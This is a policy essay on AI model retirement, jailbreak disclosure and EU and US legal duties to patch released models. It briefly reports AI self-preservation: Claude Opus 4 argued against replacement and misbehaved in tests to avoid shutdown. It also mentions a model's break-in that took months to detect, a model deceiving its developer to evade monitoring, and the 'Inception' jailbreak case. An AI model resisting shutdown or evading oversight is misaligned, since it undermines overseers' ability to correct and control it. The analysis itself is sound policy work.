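Anthropic's relationship with the government changed more than the model did. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to let federal experts test its most advanced models before release, tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, and keep a 24-hour watch on the main channels for reporting them.

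Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can obtain it. Anthropic says it will start on countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. The proposal doesn't set a score at which a company should take its model down, although the dispute in June was about taking a model down.

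### The safety case for early retirement

Developers retire most models for practical reasons. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's 2026 *Deprecation notice* to developers mentions reliability and a simpler choice of models. But safety can also be a reason to retire a model early.

People keep adding to the list of jailbreaks that work on a model, and the tools for finding new ones improve. The developer meanwhile has less reason to maintain a model that few people use. Without regular retraining, its filters miss more and more new jailbreaks, as in the experiment described earlier. A company that keeps ten models has to maintain the defences of all ten, and an attacker can choose the weakest. If each model had a 5% chance of having an unrepaired serious jailbreak on a given day, independently of the others, there would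 be a 40% chance that at least one of them did. (Models from the same company share many weaknesses, so the true figure would probably be lower.)

Retiring a model has its own risks, because the replacement has flaws that nobody has found yet. It also stops outside researchers from finding the old model's remaining flaws, some of which the new one may have inherited.

### Do new products get a quiet period?

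*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found evidence that software is not most dangerous just after release, as would be expected if the easiest flaws surfaced first. The study covered 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and several web servers. It compared the time from release to the first publicly reported flaw that attackers could exploit with the time from that flaw to the second.

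In 62% of software releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and second. If people found flaws at a steady pace, this would happen about half the time. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and this wait was typically 1.54 times as long as the next. Clark and colleagues call the quiet period before the first flaw a "honeymoon" and suggest that attackers need time to get to know a new program.

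Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions of the same program. These can't have been easy to find, or someone would have found them in the earlier versions. They also surfaced relatively sooner than flaws in new code, which fits the idea that familiarity helps attackers.

Microsoft credited safer development methods when people found 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP. But XP had been on sale for six years by then, and people had found only 28 in its own first year. Some of that increase must reflect the growing number of people searching for flaws in any software.

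The evidence for a quiet period is weaker than it looks from the overall figures. The first interval was longer than the second in 50% of releases in 2001 and 49% in 2004, no better than chance. Companies often announce several flaws together, which would shorten the second interval even if attackers had learned nothing. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. When these flaws were included, the median wait fell to 83 days and the typical ratio of the first interval to the second fell to 1.0, so the advantage disappeared.

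AI models resemble that last group, because attackers can immediately try prompts that worked on the previous model. Some known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day.

Flaws that take closer study of a particular model to find could still go unnoticed for a while after release. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, three weeks after launch, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That is little evidence either way, because the public had been able to use the model for only about three of those days.

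### When is the old model safer?

When to retire a model depends on how the rate at which people discover its flaws changes with age. The model in the earlier example had 60 easy flaws, which take an average of a week to find, and 40 hard ones, which take an average of four years. After a year, people have found 69 flaws and the developer has fixed them, so 31 hard ones remain. Suppose its replacement also has 40 hard flaws, but only ten easy ones, because the developer has learned to remove the rest before release.

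| Attack methods over the next year | Flaws found in the old model | Flaws found in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 | 19 |
| Hard flaws surface eight times as fast in both models | 27 | 45 |
| Hard flaws surface eight times as fast in the old model only | 27 | 19 |

If attack methods haven't changed, an old model is safer than a new one because people have already found its easy flaws. A better attack method makes the old model much more dangerous, but the old model is still safer if the method works equally well on both. The new model is safer only if it resists the method better, for example because its developer trained it on the latest jailbreaks. To justify retiring the old model because of new attacks, a developer should therefore test those attacks on both models.

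Age is less of an advantage if all flaws are equally hard to find. At the software rate of 0.24 per year, a repaired model would still have 79% of its original flaws after a year. A replacement that started with 21% fewer flaws than the original did would be just as safe.

All of this assumes that the developer fixes the flaws people find. If the developer doesn't, the old model in the example still has all 69 known flaws, and attackers can look them up. A developer that no longer wants to maintain a model should therefore switch it off.

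Counting flaws also ignores how much damage each can do. A jailbreak of a more capable model can be far more dangerous, so a replacement with fewer flaws isn't necessarily safer. A developer could keep the old model for tasks it does well enough and give only some users the new one, but would then have to maintain both.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic retire models

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It can move faster for safety or legal reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which will leave its developer platform on 14 January 2027. Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

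Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Its recent models have been available to developers for little more than a year, with Claude Opus 4.1 lasting 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasting 14. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model can remain in use after Anthropic has retired it.

Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences the model expresses, without promising to act on them. One reason is safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid being shut down. Anthropic also considers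 it possible, though speculative, that retirement matters morally for the models' own sake.

Preserving a model's weights also lets researchers test it later with methods that didn't exist when it was in service, and lets the company bring it back if its replacement turns out to be worse. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Opus 3, retired in January 2026, is still available to paying users and, on request, to developers. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

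#### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) says some of these customers needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. According to TechRadar, the company said that newer models had addressed most of the complaints and that only 0.1% of users (100,000 in every 100 million) still chose GPT-4o each day. A campaign called #keep4o (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". When the host of a live podcast told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,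 that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in, Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", according to Fortune (2026).

Business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers will have it for 11 months longer than ordinary users. A dangerous flaw in the weights is therefore unlikely to explain the short notice. OpenAI could have given ChatGPT's users the three months' notice it gave developers.

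## Who must keep fixing a released model, and for how long?

Neither the EU nor the US yet requires developers to keep repairing AI models for a set number of years. From December 2027, EU law will require about five years of security fixes for most software sold there, but it probably won't cover chatbots that people use only through a website. In the EU and California, developers of the largest models must already report some serious incidents, mostly after something has gone badly wrong.

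The main laws reach different models:

| Law | Hosted models | Open-weight models | People who modify a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only as part of the same company's app or device | If supplied commercially | If they supply a substantially changed version |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Yes | Yes | If they use over a third of the original training compute |
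| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | If supplied commercially | If they supply a substantially changed version |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Largest models only | Largest models only | Only if their own training is just as large |

### Five years of security fixes

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. Buyers must be able to see the period's end date when they buy, and each update must stay available for at least ten years.

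The exception for short-lived products could matter a lot for AI. Recent Claude models have been available to developers for little more than a year, so a company could argue that a year of support is enough. A manufacturer may also repair only its newest version, provided users of older versions can switch to it without paying for the new version or for changes to their own systems. A developer could therefore respond to a flaw in an old model by offering the next one. But a clinic that has tested the old model on its own patients would probably have to pay for new tests before switching.

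Whether the act covers a hosted model depends on how people reach it. The act covers remote computing that a product needs to work, if the product's manufacturer is responsible for that computing. The act's own example is a phone app that relies on the manufacturer's online service, so an AI company's phone app and the model behind it seem to be covered. The same model is probably outside the act when people use it through a website or an unrelated company's app. A separate EU directive on network security applies to cloud services, but it deals mainly with how companies protect their own systems.

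#### Free software and open weights

The act does not cover developers that publish open-source software without making money from it. It may cover a company that gives such software away in order to sell something else, such as technical support at a profit.

It is less clear how this applies to open weights. The act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers. It also defines open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training code or data, and some restrict how people may use the model. These developers can't assume the rules for open-source software apply to them.

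A company that builds a free component into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product. EDK II, a firmware project, had no maintainer for its networking package. Each server maker that used EDK II would have to repair its own firmware even if no volunteer repaired the shared code. The same would apply to a company that sells a medical assistant built on a free model.

The act has lighter rules for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give long-term support to open-source software meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines under the act.

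### Reports within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies had previously shared such information mainly by choice. The duty also covers products put on sale before the act's other rules start.

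The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For other severe incidents, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what they can do to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the authorities can.

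Reports go through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform opened on the day the duty began, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), part of cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide to the act. Because a report on an unpatched flaw could help attackers, the national security team that receives it can delay sharing it with other countries. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these delays in December 2025.

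Official guidance is confusing about when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists them alongside manufacturers, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says they will use the platform "once applicable". The act's timetable, reproduced in springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, probably explains the difference. The article on reporting applies from September 2026, but the article that extends it to stewards isn't among the provisions that take effect early, so it should apply only from December 2027.

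Manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, even if they know about it. It is also uncertain which jailbreaks count as exploitation. Someone who uses their own account to get forbidden instructions hasn't broken into anybody's computer, but an email from a stranger that takes control of a person's AI assistant looks much more like an ordinary attack.

ENISA must report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. These reports could help researchers measure how long flaws go undiscovered if manufacturers stated when each flaw entered the product, but the act doesn't require them to give that date.

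### What the AI Act adds

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce serious risks. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

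A code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives developers two days to file a first report if a model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten days for a death.

These duties apply to open-weight models too. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open-weight model, such an order could end official downloads but wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

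Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a small model's safeguards, which can cost about $200, uses far less than that but may make the model much more dangerous.

The AI Act's rules on corrective action are more detailed for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. If a provider finds that its system breaks the rules, it has to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. It normally has to report a serious incident within 15 days. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical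 devices.

Releasing a high-risk system as open source doesn't exempt it. A company becomes responsible as the provider if it substantially modifies such a system or puts an ordinary model to a high-risk use.

### Who pays for the damage?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer if a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. They must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for them to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume either one when the evidence makes it likely.

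Lawyers disagreed about whether software alone counted as a product under the 1985 directive. The new one explicitly includes software, whether people install it or use it over a network. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

The directive doesn't require anybody to publish updates, but it can make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a missing one. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant in March 2027. In May it learns that a stranger's email can make the assistant delete files, and in August somebody loses their family photographs that way. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was a missing safety update that it could have supplied. If the company had published the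 update in June and the owner hadn't installed it, the claim would be much weaker.

Bad advice from a chatbot is a harder case. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an incorrect health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive also says information isn't a product. A developer could argue that the chatbot's answer is only information, but an injured user could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

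#### The defence that nobody could have found the flaw

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 1997 the EU's highest court held that this depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer or its industry knew.

An English case from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, shows how narrow the defence can be. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to show which bags were infected. The judge still rejected the defence, because the risk itself was known.

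If courts follow that reasoning, the defence may protect makers against claims over a new class of flaw, but not over a new instance of a known class. It wouldn't have helped with Heartbleed. A chip maker would have had a better argument about Spectre, though its opponents could have cited Colin Percival's warnings from the mid-2000s.

Jailbreaks are now a well-known kind of attack, so a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen them. The user would still have to show that a particular jailbreak makes the model defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and people can't reasonably expect a model to resist every jailbreak.

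The defence gets weaker over time for a hosted model because the directive also counts knowledge gained while the product is under the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a new class of attack in 2028, a developer that still offers its 2027 model can't rely only on what was known in 2027. The same may apply to open weights, because the directive's definition of control includes being able to supply updates. A developer that can publish a corrected version might therefore still have legal control, even though it can't change the copies people already have.

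Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive, and countries with such exclusions can keep them. Any new exclusion must be limited to particular kinds of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate.

### Do the time limits fit the discovery times?

Under the new directive, a person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if the injury was so slow to appear that they couldn't sue within ten.

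At the discovery rate for open-source software, 0.24 per year, the main limits compare with the measured times as follows:

| Time limit | Flaws still hidden at the limit | A case that took longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (minimum software support in most cases) | 30% | The average flaw in OpenSSL, about 7 years |
| 10 years (normal liability) | 9% | The EDK II flaw, 18 years |
| 25 years (slow injuries) | 0.2% | The OpenBSD flaw, 27 years |

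The last percentage is rough because the fitted curve is unreliable beyond about 14 years. The 25-year limit applies only to injuries, so it wouldn't help somebody whose server was hacked through a very old flaw.

The hormone drug diethylstilbestrol caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it. The first patients were 15 to 22 years old, so a ten-year limit would have expired before any of them fell ill. A 25-year limit would have given them time to sue, but it would have expired before other daughters developed the cancer in their sixties.

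For drugs, the ten-year liability period starts when a particular package goes on the market, so a patient who bought a pill last year is protected even if the drug was first sold 40 years ago. The starting date is less clear for a model that millions of people use through the same service. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but developers and courts may disagree about which updates are substantial.

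Most known AI flaws have surfaced well within these limits. Among flaws with good dates, the one that stayed hidden longest was GPT-2 and GPT-3's inability to repeat certain strings, which took almost four years to find. But language models haven't been in wide use long enough for anyone to have found a flaw after ten years.

### American duties to report and warn

US drug makers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. This duty has no fixed end date while the drug remains approved. It helps uncover latent harms because makers must report a reaction even without proof that the drug caused it.

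California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, whether they host the models or publish the weights. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most jailbreaks wouldn't count as such incidents, which include a catastrophe caused by a model and a loss of control that injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test and shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe.

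New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened. A short deadline does little if nobody notices the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its models, and a deadline counted from discovery would not have started until then.

Neither law requires a developer to keep repairing a model for a set period, and federal policy could weaken both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

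Ordinary injury law adds a duty to warn in many US states. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, says a seller should warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions have to hold:

- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it.
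- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of the warning.

The developer of a hosted model can usually meet the second and third conditions because its users have accounts. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who downloaded it, although it can post a warning on the download page. Under the *Restatement*, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it to.

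American courts are still deciding whether AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI where they concerned the app's design. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

### How does an outsider report a flaw in a model?

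Software researchers have a well-known routine for reporting flaws privately, and they can ask a coordinator for help if the maker doesn't respond. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that flaw reporting in AI lags far behind. A researcher may not know whether a company accepts reports about a model's behaviour, and testing the flaw may break the company's terms of use.

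One proposal has three parts. Researchers would send reports in a standard format and follow agreed rules for testing. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not only traditional security holes, and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might concern.

A standard format is especially useful for language models because their answers vary. A claim that a model "gave dangerous advice" is hard to check or reproduce unless the report includes the exact version, the input and how often the problem occurred, such as in seven of 20 attempts. The shared system would help because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

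The European Union's act creates part of such a system for the products it covers. Anyone can voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national security team or to ENISA. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team must tell the manufacturer. The act also protects people from extra liability for merely reporting a flaw, but it doesn't guarantee immunity for how they found it. A researcher who broke a company's terms could still be held liable.

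#### The "Inception" jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled software vulnerabilities for decades and now handles some AI flaws too. In April 2025, its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described Inception, a jailbreak reported by David Kuzsmar that worked on services from eight companies. The center considered the jailbreak low in severity on its own but was concerned that the same weakness affected so many services.

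The center had told Anthropic and four other companies on 6 March, 50 days before publication. X, which offers the Grok chatbot, got 17 days' notice. The center wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but its company-by-company list contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability".

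The name Inception reappeared on 5 December in *Anthropic* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr that links to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to the report, a researcher working with CERT staff described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says Anthropic marked both as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic hasn't answered his messages.

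If this is the jailbreak from 2025, as its name and the link to CERT suggest, Anthropic had known about it for about 20 months. The company had replaced its main models more than once in that time. An early fix may have worked on the older models and failed on a newer one, or "resolved" may have meant only that somebody closed the report. The account comes from one researcher and doesn't show how much dangerous detail the jailbreak could still extract.

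Still, repeating the original prompts before each release is one of the easiest safety tests to run. A developer whose model failed even this test would have good reason to doubt its other repairs, though passing would prove little.

None of the laws described above clearly required Anthropic to reply. From December 2027, manufacturers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act will need a contact address for vulnerability reports and a policy for handling them. That should help outsiders reach the right person, but only if the company treats a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

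### How long should a duty to patch last?

A duty to patch could last for a fixed period, for as long as people use the model, or for as long as the developer controls it.

#### While the developer controls the model

This rule suits hosted models because the developer can repair them until it shuts them down, and nobody can use them after that. The rule may encourage developers to retire models early, which would hurt customers who depend on them, but a minimum notice period would limit the harm.

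If the same rule treated control as possession, a developer's duty to fix an open-weight model would end on the day it published the weights, when repair becomes hardest. A company could also escape responsibility for a troublesome hosted model by publishing its weights.

#### While people use the model

A duty that lasts as long as the model is in use would protect users the most, but it could last for decades if a few people keep using the model. Almost three years after the Heartbleed patch came out, just under 200,000 online services were still vulnerable. The developer of an open-weight model can't count the model's users, so it would never know when its duty had ended. For a hosted model, this rule is almost the same as one based on control, because the developer decides when use ends.

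#### For a fixed period

A fixed period is easier to plan for, and it can cover most of the damage if people move to newer models quickly. The earlier comparison of release choices assumed that use of an open-weight model halves every 18 months. If flaws also surface at the software rate of 0.24 per year, the damage from flaws found by year t, as a share of all expected damage, is:

1 − exp(−0.70t)

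The 0.70 is the discovery rate plus the rate at which use declines, which is 0.46 per year. Flaws found in the first year account for about half of the expected damage, those found in the first three years for 88%, and those found in the first five for 97%. A duty to fix flaws for three to five years would therefore cover most of the damage that patches could prevent for users who install them.

The result is different for equipment that people keep for many years. If a hospital device uses the same model at a constant rate for 15 years, flaws found after the fifth year account for about 17% of the damage. The support period should therefore depend on how long people are likely to use the product, as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act. Five years is too short for long-lived equipment.

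#### Would long duties deter open release?

The strongest argument against a long duty is that it could discourage people from giving models away. A university group may release a model at the end of a three-year grant, when nobody has the money or computers to retrain it. If releasing the model meant five more years of fixing it, the group might publish only a paper, and other researchers couldn't study the weights.

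Open-source developers made a similar argument while the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which supports the free programming language Python, warned that the draft could make it liable for other companies' products. Legislators evidently took the concern seriously, because the final act includes exemptions for non-commercial software and lighter rules for open-source stewards.

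There is some evidence that legal uncertainty can affect open-weight releases. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't give people or companies based in the EU the right to use its image-reading models directly. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation when it held back an earlier model of this kind in 2024. But that dispute was mainly about data protection, so it doesn't show how companies would respond to a duty to patch.

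The objection is much weaker for a large company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. It usually has staff working on the next model and could publish warnings and corrected versions of the old one for a few years. Open weights also let others take over repairs, which nobody can do for a hosted model after its developer switches it off.

A reasonable compromise would require every commercial developer to accept flaw reports and publish warnings, and to supply corrected weights for a fixed period. Companies that build a free model into a paid product would be responsible for that product for as long as they support it. Volunteers and universities would have no duty to retrain anything, but they could state on the download page whether anyone still maintains the model. Some free models would have no maintainer, but a company considering one would know that it had to do the repairs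 itself.
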